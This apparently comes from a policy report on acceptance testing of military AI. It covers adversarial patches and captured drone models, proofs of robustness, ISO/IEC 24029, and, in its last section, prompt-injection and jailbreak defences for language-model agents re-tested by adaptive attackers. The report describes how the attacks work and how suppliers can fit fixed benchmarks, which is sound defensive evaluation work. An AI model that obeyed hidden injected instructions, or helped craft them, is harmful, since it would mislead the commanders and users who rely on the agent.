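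A bigger mismatch between the model a patch was designed for and the model it is used against weakens the attack considerably. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed to fool image classifiers reduced the mean average precision of five detectors by only 8% to 9% of its original value. Adding ordinary image noise raised the loss to between 33% and 57%, but the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the patch may have contributed little to that loss.

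Older findings conflict on whether patches made for one detector fool others. Du and colleagues cite work in which patches made for YOLOv2 transferred badly to Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Adhikari and colleagues cite work in which patches made for YOLO did fool Faster R-CNN, and in which designing a patch against several detectors at once made it work more widely. A tester simulating an enemy without access to the model should therefore use several substitute models and keep the most damaging result, because one badly chosen substitute would make almost any detector look safe.

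The undefended RAND classifier lost nearly as much to the uninformed attacker as to the informed one, but the adversarially trained classifier in *RobustBlack* resisted black-box attacks far better than white-box ones. The attacker's assumed knowledge therefore affects the score of a hardened model, the kind a careful buyer would choose, much more than that of an undefended one.

### What an enemy learns from a captured drone

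A model is harder to keep secret inside a weapon than on a server, because the enemy can recover the weapon. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a breakdown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could use AI to search for and select targets. The drone used a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson module, which anyone can buy. Ukrainian officials reported an Nvidia module in a modified Shahed drone the same year.

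These recoveries show that the electronics of AI-equipped drones can survive well enough for an opponent to identify the parts, but identifying a circuit board is much easier than reading an encrypted file from it. There appears to be no public account of whether Ukrainian engineers extracted a working model from either drone, whether Russia has done so with a Western one, or whether anyone has designed camouflage from captured weights. Either side would have good reason to keep that secret.

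An enemy who extracts the software gains three advantages over a transfer attacker. It can use the weights to search directly for a pattern that fools this model. It can learn from the surrounding code how the drone crops, shrinks and compresses each image before the model processes it, and how many detections in a row the drone needs before it acts. RAND recommended running models at several scales so that a patch effective at one fails at another, but an enemy with the code would know the scales and could design a patch for all of them. The enemy can also test patches on a bench for as long as it likes, with nobody logging the attempts.

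Encryption, and hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it, can keep the enemy from getting the weights of a captured drone. The enemy can still show the drone pictures and watch what it does, which allows a black-box attack with no limit on queries. If the enemy recovers the weights, the attack becomes white-box.

An armed force that buys a commercial drone should assume that its enemy owns the same model, since buying a copy is easier than capturing one. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested a patterned umbrella on three commercial drones that follow a person by camera, without access to their software. The umbrella made drones come closer than they should. All three were vulnerable, and some crashed at high speed. An attacker may not even need a copy, since the supplier may have built its detector from a public one. Du and colleagues retrained a published YOLOv3 on a public set of overhead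 car images, and they list the use of a detector from open-source code as one reason to assume a white-box attacker.

Munitions are routinely lost, and a single one that reaches the enemy in readable condition exposes every copy that runs the same model. If each munition fired has an independent chance $c$ of reaching the enemy in that condition, the chance that at least one of $n$ does is $1-(1-c)^n$. For 1,000 munitions fired, that is 63% if $c$ is one in 1,000 and over 99% if $c$ is one in 200. These values of $c$ are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

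Replacing a model lost to the enemy helps less than changing a stolen password. RAND tried splitting the training data among three models to keep two in reserve. Each was weaker because it had less data, and they kept 10% to 12% accuracy under the same black-box attack that left a model trained on all the data with 18%. Training the replacement on all the data avoids this weakness, but the enemy may now have a good substitute on which to develop attacks against it. In RAND's five-level test, attacks developed on a substitute with the wrong architecture but the right data still cut accuracy by 57 percentage points.

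### The likely attacker or the worst one

The argument for testing only against the likely attacker is mainly that robustness to a white-box attacker usually requires more computation and sacrifices some accuracy on unaltered images. A buyer who insists on it may therefore turn down the detector that would have found more launchers in practice. RAND advises the Pentagon to work out what an enemy can plausibly do, and at what cost, before deciding how to respond. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an enemy with access to the computers will often find it easier to attack the AI's software and data than to design an adversarial input. Money spent on resisting white-box patches might do more good if spent on network security.

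The argument for the worst attacker is that secrecy can end without warning, and the buyer can't restore it. Take the invented vehicle classifier that kept 81% accuracy against a transfer attack and 36% against a white-box one. If the chance of a leak during its service is $p$, its expected accuracy under attack is

$$0.81(1-p)+0.36p = 0.81-0.45p,$$

which stays above a 70% threshold as long as $p$ is below about 24%. A buyer confident in its security might accept that. But after a leak, accuracy under attack would be 36% everywhere at once, possibly for months before anyone noticed, because a patch that hides a vehicle leaves no alarm to investigate.

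Much of the disagreement goes away when the requirement specifies what the attacker knows separately from what the attacker can change. RAND's field test combined full knowledge of the model with a printed patch seen from a moving drone. This test is demanding but also realistic for a weapon that the enemy can capture. Pixel-level white-box tests let the attacker alter the image directly, which someone painting a roof cannot do, so a buyer could keep them as a cheap early screen and set the acceptance threshold on the physical attack.

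The requirement for an exported munition, or for any drone expected to crash in enemy territory, should assume from the first day that attackers have white-box access to the model and know its preprocessing. Foreign owners may also resell an exported weapon, lose it or change sides. If the exported version runs the same model as the exporter's own fleet, losing it exposes the fleet too.

A cloud service sends only answers to the field, so its users never hold the weights. An enemy may still be able to query the model by obtaining an account, stealing a soldier's tablet or using a civilian version of the service. The requirement should assume a black-box attacker who can make a stated number of queries and transfer attacks from the best public substitute models. The number should be high because attackers can spread queries over many accounts. If the provider has published the weights or sells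 the model for use on customers' own machines, the requirement should assume a white-box attacker.

An enemy has the least access to a sensor kept at home, such as a radar or a satellite ground station whose software never leaves a guarded building. The enemy can choose what the sensor sees but rarely learns how it responded, so it is reasonable to base the acceptance threshold on attacks transferred from several substitute models. Even here, the National Academies committee warned that Air Force testers can't test for every possible breach, although it regarded denying access as the first line of defence. The buyer should therefore also run a white-box test and record the result, without making acceptance depend on it. The buyer would then know before a breach how much accuracy it could lose and whether to have a replacement model ready.

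## Proven bounds: a collision-avoidance network, randomized smoothing and ISO/IEC 24029

Robust accuracy measured by attack can only fall as testers try stronger attacks, because it counts every image they have failed to break. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters its answer. Later attacks within the same limits can't lower this figure, so the model's true robust accuracy is at least that high.

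A proof would have prevented the argument over latent defects in the vehicle classifier. If the supplier proves that the classifier stays correct on 700 of 1,000 test images under every pixel change within 8/255, an attack published in 2028 can't reduce that count. The test images are only a sample, so the 95% lower bound on the share of new images with the same guarantee is about 67.5%. The proof also covers only those pixel changes, so it doesn't rule out other attacks, such as putting a sticker on the vehicle.

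### Proving what a collision-avoidance network will advise

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. The networks take five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tried a new proof program on these networks.

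One proven property is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The proof covers every combination of the five inputs within stated ranges, which testing cannot do. It took about five and a half hours for one network. Proving that the same network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away took about 50 hours. The program disproved a third property after about 11 hours by finding an input that violated it.

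The proofs are slow because of a simple operation called a ReLU, in which a hidden unit replaces any negative value with zero. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1, one unit that computes the larger of $x$ and 0, another that computes the larger of $−x$ and 0, and an output that is their sum. The output can never exceed 1. But a program that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that the output is at most 2, not that it stays below 1.5.

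The program can fix this by treating positive and negative $x$ separately. One unit is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1 in both. But every unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can produce up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. Reluplex postpones splitting units into cases for as long as it can, which let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times larger than earlier programs could.

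A collision-avoidance network is also easier to specify than an image classifier. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on such proofs, distinguishes global properties, which cover all valid inputs, from local ones, which cover the surroundings of one test example. An engineer can write a global rule for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that make up a tank. Proofs about the vehicle classifier would therefore be local, each covering one photograph and small changes to it.

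### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared these proof programs, which they call verifiers, in a yearly competition since 2020. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the latest round (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

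The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside classifiers of small photographs, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A verifier can sometimes prove a property of a network that large if only a few pixels may change. Proving that VGG-16 resists changes across the whole image that are large enough to matter in practice is far harder, so a supplier who says its tool can verify large networks should also state the perturbation budget.

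The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, improves on the simple ranges in the example above by bounding each unit with straight lines. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the first unit is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second is at most $(1-x)/2$. The two lines add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without splitting any cases. On real networks the lines are less exact, so the tool also splits some units, working through many cases at once on a graphics processor.

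The competition's time limits suggest how much verification a buyer could practically do. The organisers cap each set of problems at six hours in total, which would allow 3.6 minutes per question for a set of 100. At that rate, 1,000 test images would take at most 60 hours on one machine. If time runs out on an image, its robustness is neither proved nor disproved, and an acceptance test should count it as a failure. Otherwise the supplier would gain by submitting a network too complicated to verify.

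A verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, so one mistake cancels 15 successes. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. An incorrect proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input. A buyer should run a second, independently written verifier where possible, and attack the images that the first one certified. A successful attack within the budget would show that something is wrong with the proofs.

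Rounding is a less obvious source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so an answer close to the boundary between two classes can differ between machines. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the problem's limits slightly, so in principle both a proof and a counterexample could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to stay exactly within the input limits and checked its effect with fixed versions of the software. They acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them.

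This matters more on a drone, because its small processor often runs the network at lower numerical precision than the developer used. The contract should require proofs for the delivered version and specify the software and number format that the drone will use.

### The radius that random noise guarantees

Randomized smoothing avoids the growth in cases because the proof doesn't depend on the network's structure. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

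Suppose the network classifies a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies as "truck" and at most a share $p_B$ as any other single class. An attacker changes the image by $\delta$, whose size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The noisy copies of the altered image form the same cloud as before, moved by $\delta$. The two clouds overlap, so a network that answers "truck" for most of the first must also do so for part of the second. "Truck" loses the most votes if all the copies that received this answer lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. In this worst case, the "truck" copies are those less than $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the centre in the direction of $\delta$. The attack moves the centre $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard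 deviations in that direction, so the share of "truck" answers is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

The same argument in reverse limits the share of any other class to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

"Truck" still wins if the first share is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions in the brackets, and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the certified radius:

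$$\|\delta\| < R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. No attack smaller than that can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know about the network.

But a radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, each can move by only $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, which is 0.0017, or 0.42 of a level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker changes only 1% of the values, each can move by about 4 levels. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 is a change of size 1, which exceeds the radius. If a sheet of paper covers 2% of the picture and changes each value beneath it by half the scale, the change has a size of about 27, more than 40 times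 the radius.

Smoothing can't cover the usual budget of 8/255 on every value at this resolution either. A change of 8/255 to all 150,528 values has a size of 12.2, so the certificate would need a radius that large. Testers estimate $p_A$ by sampling, as Cohen and colleagues did with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8 times $\sigma$. A radius of 12.2 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise.

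Noise also makes ordinary recognition harder. On ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly with $\sigma=0.25$ and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, they classified only 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3.

Because the certificates rely on sampling, about one in 1,000 could be wrong by chance at 99.9% confidence, which makes a smoothed classifier's proof slightly weaker than a verifier's. Testing 1,000 images also takes 100 million classifications, or 28 hours at 1,000 a second. In flight, the drone must classify many noisy copies of each image, and the contract should specify how many. If a supplier certifies a smoothed classifier but installs the network without the noise, the certificate doesn't cover the delivered system.

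### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

Certified accuracy has since improved a great deal. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (Huanran Chen, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported over 70% at the same radius on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

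For changes of up to 8/255 per value, developers usually train the network so that a verifier's bounds are tight. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 photographs this way in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024). The table compares these certified figures with the highest scores under attack on RobustBench.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Certified accuracy | Highest accuracy under attack |
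|---|---|---|
| Total change of 0.5 | Just over 70% | About 85% |
| 8/255 on every value | About 35% | 73.7% |

The 39-point gap in the last row is between different networks, so it does not measure error in the attack results. De Palma and colleagues' network classifies about 53% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 93.7% for the leader on RobustBench. When a network is trained so that its robustness can be proven, its accuracy under strong attack is usually close to its certified accuracy. Most of the gap therefore comes from the accuracy lost in making a network simple enough to prove things about.

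Some of the gap comes from the proofs. A verifier may fail to prove that an answer is robust even when no attacker could change it, as the range-tracking program did with the one-input network. Randomized smoothing assumes the worst network consistent with the vote shares, and the real one is usually more robust. Attackers may also have missed weaknesses in the leading model. Nobody appears to have proved a useful lower bound for that model at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy could in theory be much lower than 73.7%.

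A buyer of the vehicle classifier should still probably choose the unproven network. New attacks would have to lower its accuracy under attack by 39 points before the provable network overtook it, and nine years of new attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by only three. Even then, the unproven network would be much better on ordinary images. But for a small control network like those in ACAS Xu, a buyer can reasonably make a proof a condition of acceptance, because the network has few inputs, a proof takes hours or days, and one wrong output can cause a collision.

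### Certificates against patches

Certificates for small pixel changes don't help against a printed sheet on a vehicle's roof, but researchers have designed others for such patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) presents one for image classifiers. It assumes the attacker can put anything inside one patch of up to a stated size, anywhere in the image.

The system masks part of the image, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The developers choose the positions so that at least one mask covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If all the masked images get the same answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system takes each masked image that got a minority answer, adds every other mask in turn, and accepts that answer only if it never changes. If no minority answer passes, the system returns the majority answer.

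The guarantee holds for an image if the network classifies it correctly with every possible pair of masks, which the tester can check without running an attack. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the network answers wrongly, adding the mask that covers the patch hides every hostile pixel. The network then answers correctly, and the system rejects the first answer because it changed. If the first mask covers the patch, the network answers correctly, and its answer stays the same whichever second mask is added.

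Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs. This kind of certificate suits camouflage better than any pixel budget because the proof covers every possible pattern. The tester doesn't need to simulate ink, glare or viewing angle as long as the sheet stays inside the permitted area.

The certificate's weak point is its size limit. The roof patches that Du and colleagues tested measured 1.19 × 0.84 m, about 12% of the area of a 4.5 × 1.8 m car. The 2% certificate covers such a patch only if the car fills less than about a sixth of the picture, but a drone's software often crops the image tightly around each vehicle. Larger masks would cover the patch but also hide more of the vehicle. An enemy can also use two patches, and the certificate covers only one.

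Detectors are harder to certify because they must find the object as well as name it. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), from some of the same researchers, blanks out everything on one side of a line, repeats this with lines in different places, and combines the detections. For some lines, the patch lies entirely in the blank part. The system guarantees only that at least one reported box will overlap the object. A contract requiring "certified detection" would need to state how much overlap counts and set a separate limit on false alarms.

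### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

A buyer might want to cite a standard instead of writing all this into a contract. The main candidate is the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The two international standards bodies that publish it sell parts 1 and 2, with only the opening clauses free to read, but the full draft of part 3 is public.

| Part | Status | What a supplier must state | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
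| 1, overview | Technical report, 2021 | Nothing | None: thresholds depend on the case |
| 2, formal methods (proofs) | International standard, 2023 | The range of inputs, the permitted outputs and the property | None in the free clauses |
| 3, statistical methods | Draft, December 2025 | The intended use, the disturbances, the threshold and the reasons for it | None: the supplier sets one |

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives background but sets no requirements, so a supplier can't meaningfully claim to conform to it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in 2023. Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system could satisfy literally.

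Part 1 also sets out six steps: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. If the system misses its goals, the process returns to an earlier step, where the team may "modify or add metrics". This is reasonable for a developer who is still learning what to measure, but in an acceptance test it would let a supplier change the metrics after failing. A contract that cites part 1 should therefore fix the metrics before testing starts.

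Part 2 is stricter about definitions. For a stability criterion, which checks whether the answer stays the same, it requires the supplier to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The supplier of the vehicle classifier might write: "for each test image, the predicted class is the same for every image within 8/255 of it." To compare two networks accurately, a buyer has to use the same task, input range and objective for both. That would stop two suppliers from advertising certificates for different perturbation budgets as if they were equivalent.

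But a statement in that form can be complete and still describe a poor system. For example, a classifier may have a well-defined stability property on every image for which it is certified, but be certified on only 5% of test images. The analysis can also end without a proof or a counterexample, and the contract has to specify what happens then.

### The draft on statistical testing

Part 3 covers measurement by sampling, so it matters more for ordinary acceptance tests. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and Greece's standards body published it for comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026, according to its listing (2026). ISO does not appear to have issued a final version, and the text may change.

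The draft requires the supplier to specify and document its robustness objectives and how it will measure them. The supplier must also describe the intended conditions of use, justify its choice of data, and test the system against each expected disturbance separately and in combination. It must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it. These requirements go further than the Pentagon's manual, and a contracting officer could use them as a template.

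A supplier that hasn't set a threshold at the start of the project must do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The supplier can therefore measure its system's performance first and choose a threshold just below it. A buyer can prevent this by setting the threshold in the contract.

One of the draft's methods assesses a system by how far its performance drops under unusual conditions. A poor classifier can score better than a good one on this measure, as it can on attack success rate, so a clause based on it would also need a minimum accuracy under attack.

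Under the draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness, testers can compute the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, using methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method or projected gradient descent. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step, which a network can learn to resist without becoming robust. A supplier could still use either method, because the clause doesn't specify the number of steps, the attacker's knowledge or any adaptation to the defence.

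Two other provisions are useful to a military buyer. A supplier that moves a network to different hardware or number formats should check that the system still meets its thresholds. After deployment, the supplier must regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds. These retests would catch a change of season or terrain but not necessarily a new attack, because the supplier has to update the data but not the attack method.

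ISO/IEC also warns against using some measures on their own. One estimates, but does not prove, the smallest change to an input that would alter a network's answer. The draft recommends using such estimates only to compare models, so a supplier shouldn't present one as a certified radius.

Among related standards, ISO/IEC 25059 classes robustness as part of reliability, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure a classifier's performance. Citing any of these standards would require the supplier to define and document its tests, but the buyer would still have to set the pass threshold and describe the attacker.

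### The argument over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar problem. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but leaves the metrics and thresholds to technical standards.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this leaves companies to interpret the law for themselves and invites arbitrary choices. They divide robustness into the aspect of performance that should stay stable and the changes the system should withstand. They note that a self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attack, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not. They doubted that part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 could cover such different uses in enough detail, and the two sentences on adversarial attack in the later draft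 support that doubt.

The case for the Act's approach is that one law has to cover medical scanners, recruitment software and much else, and no single threshold would suit them all. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and propose general standards for terms and principles, more specific ones for each sector, and a shared collection of tests that people can update faster than a standard. Body-armour buyers already divide the work similarly. A defence ministry could do this for vehicle recognition without waiting for a general standard.

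It would have to act on its own in any case, because the Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a supplier also sells its detector for a civilian use that the Act classes as high-risk, it would need to document the detector's robustness for that use, and a defence buyer could ask to see the documentation. But the supplier would have chosen the tests for customers who don't expect anyone to camouflage a vehicle against the camera.

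## Language-model defences that passed fixed tests

Pixel budgets and certified radii both limit how far an attacker can move an input from its original. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit, because an attacker can write almost anything the model will read. Testers have often measured language models against lists of known attacks instead, and suppliers can prepare their models for those attacks.

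This affects armed forces because they now buy general-purpose language models, some of them to run agents. An agent is a program in which a model reads documents, uses software tools and carries out multi-step tasks. The main evasion attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an opponent hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a captured document. Sahoo (2026) warns in *The Controllability Trap* that such attacks could change how a military agent interprets a commander's order without changing the order itself. Sahoo proposes that a red team manipulate the agent's context before deployment, that testers score how closely the agent's reading of each instruction matches the intended one, and that the procurement agency set the pass mark. The scoring formula has no term for the red team's skill or effort, though the score would depend heavily on both. The Pentagon's testing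 manual excludes generative AI, so the buyer of an agent has even less official guidance than the buyer of the vehicle classifier.

### Twelve defences, re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The team came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities. Two of its members, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the re-evaluations of image defences. The team presented the work at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, in 2026.

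Each defence was tested against whichever of four kinds of adaptive attacker seemed most likely to beat it. The first uses gradients and needs the model's weights. The second is a language model that learns by trial and error against the defended system. The third is an automated search that keeps revising its best attempts, and the fourth is people competing for prizes.

The fixed test for eight of the defences was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which hostile instructions appear in the material an agent reads. The fixed attack is a single template written before the defences. The automated search could query the defended system up to 800 times for each of 80 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. All rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

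| Type of defence | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 30% | 100% |
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Extra instructions to the model | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
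| Separate filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The other four defences did no better on other tests. RPO, an optimised instruction meant to stop jailbreaks, let through 96% or 98% of attacks, depending on the attacker. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, let through 100%. StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, a hidden check, failed in every case tested.

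Part of the gap in the table exists because the search had hundreds of tries and the template did not vary. But the search usually needed few tries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries.

The fixed test was even more misleading for another model, GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, the attack success rate was 0% on the fixed attack and 75% under the search. A supplier could have added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported that no attack succeeded in the fixed test. Zero successes in 80 scenarios would support only a claim that the rate is below 3.7% at 95% confidence, and only for one template.

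Hidden checks such as MELON rely on the attacker not knowing how they work. On one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it. Secrecy lowered the search's success rate by 19 percentage points, but a buyer couldn't base an acceptance threshold on it.

Some of the defences helped. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% and PIGuard lowered it to 49%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close the gap. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The twelve defences aren't a random sample. The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because most of the test attacks would have failed automatically against them. Those designs suit only some tasks.

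### Replies and newer defences

No developer of the twelve defences appears to have published a rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes people who built StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. The team accepts that adaptive attacks defeat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. One member, Chawin Sitawarin, also built the automated search that broke Meta-SecAlign.

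They attribute the failure to two flaws in Meta-SecAlign's training. It rewarded the model for resisting attacks but also penalised it for departing from the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which was the behaviour the model needed to lose. It also used weak, fixed attacks. Their new method, SecPO, instead trains the model towards the answer the undefended model gives when the hostile text is absent. For each training example, an automated attacker makes 240 attempts against the current version of the model, and the model trains on the most effective one.

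They ran this procedure on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and saved the attacks it produced. They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the saved attacks, without searching for new ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3.6-27B by Meta-SecAlign's method, and they reproduced the search attack on the same 80 scenarios:

| AgentDojo attack success rate | No defence | Meta-SecAlign's method | SecPO |
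|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's method appears to be a twelvefold improvement against the fixed attack, but it stopped the search attack in only two more scenarios out of 80. SecPO improved robustness against both attacks, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. Its 8.8% attack success rate represents seven scenarios out of 80, so the 95% upper bound is about 16%. The observed rate would meet a 10% cap, but the upper bound is well above it.

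The developers ran these tests themselves, though with kinds of attack they had not trained on. Their main tests assume that the attacker lacks the model's weights, although the developers have published them. Nobody outside the team appears to have re-tested SecPO yet. *SecOPD* (2026) describes another new defence with a similar result on a different benchmark. An attacker trained specifically against each model succeeded on 9.0% of examples against the new defence and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

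Other teams have found smaller gaps between the two kinds of test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most damaging fixed attack with the most damaging adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. A gap of that size would still turn most passes into failures.

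Defences outside the model may hold up better. Progent checks each of the agent's actions against a set of permissions, even if an attack has manipulated the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack they designed against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They stress that this was one attack template on a weak model, and that developers had validated nearly all such systems on fixed tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against a persistent automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets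 through in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret in an answer is much easier than deciding whether a plausible recommendation came from a hostile document, so the result may not carry over to an agent that advises on targets.

### How a supplier ends up fitting the test

If a contract requires an attack success rate below 10% on a named public benchmark, a supplier can meet that requirement without making the system much harder to attack, and most ways of doing so involve no dishonesty.

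The simplest way for a defence to pass a fixed test is to train on public attacks, which is normal engineering practice. In the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that sets of attacks are limited in size and that models "can quickly overfit" to the patterns in them. Such partial learning is still useful for ordinary tasks, because future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't. A filter that memorises the phrasing of 500 published attacks would have a 0% attack success rate on a test made from those 500, but might miss the first one that somebody rewrote.

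A supplier can also choose the attacker. For the same Meta-SecAlign model, *SecOPD* reports attack success rates of 28.9% for fixed attacks, 5.5% for a "basic adaptive" attack and 94.0% for the trained attacker. Under a contract that required only "an adaptive attack", the supplier could report 5.5%, which is lower than the fixed score. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents. Its developers wrote an adaptive attack against the filter, with full knowledge of the algorithm, and concluded that MINE was "the only usable defense" against it. This is better practice than using a fixed list of attacks, but the people who designed the filter also decided how an attacker would try to get round it.

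The attacker's general ability matters as well. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust, resisted every attack from three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries. When Argon itself was the attacker, resistance fell to 87%, and to 66% with the full budget of 320. A supplier that tested with last year's attacker would have reported a perfect score in good faith. (Google DeepMind's researchers had switched off the protections outside the model, so the deployed product may do better.)

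Then there is luck. Imagine a defence with a true attack success rate of 15%, tested on 100 independent cases against a limit of ten successes. It has about a 10% chance of passing. If the supplier builds ten equally good versions, tests each on fresh cases and submits the best result, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

This can happen without cheating, because teams normally try many versions and keep the one with the best score. A contract can deal with it by having the buyer run a single test on the final version, or by requiring the supplier to disclose every run.

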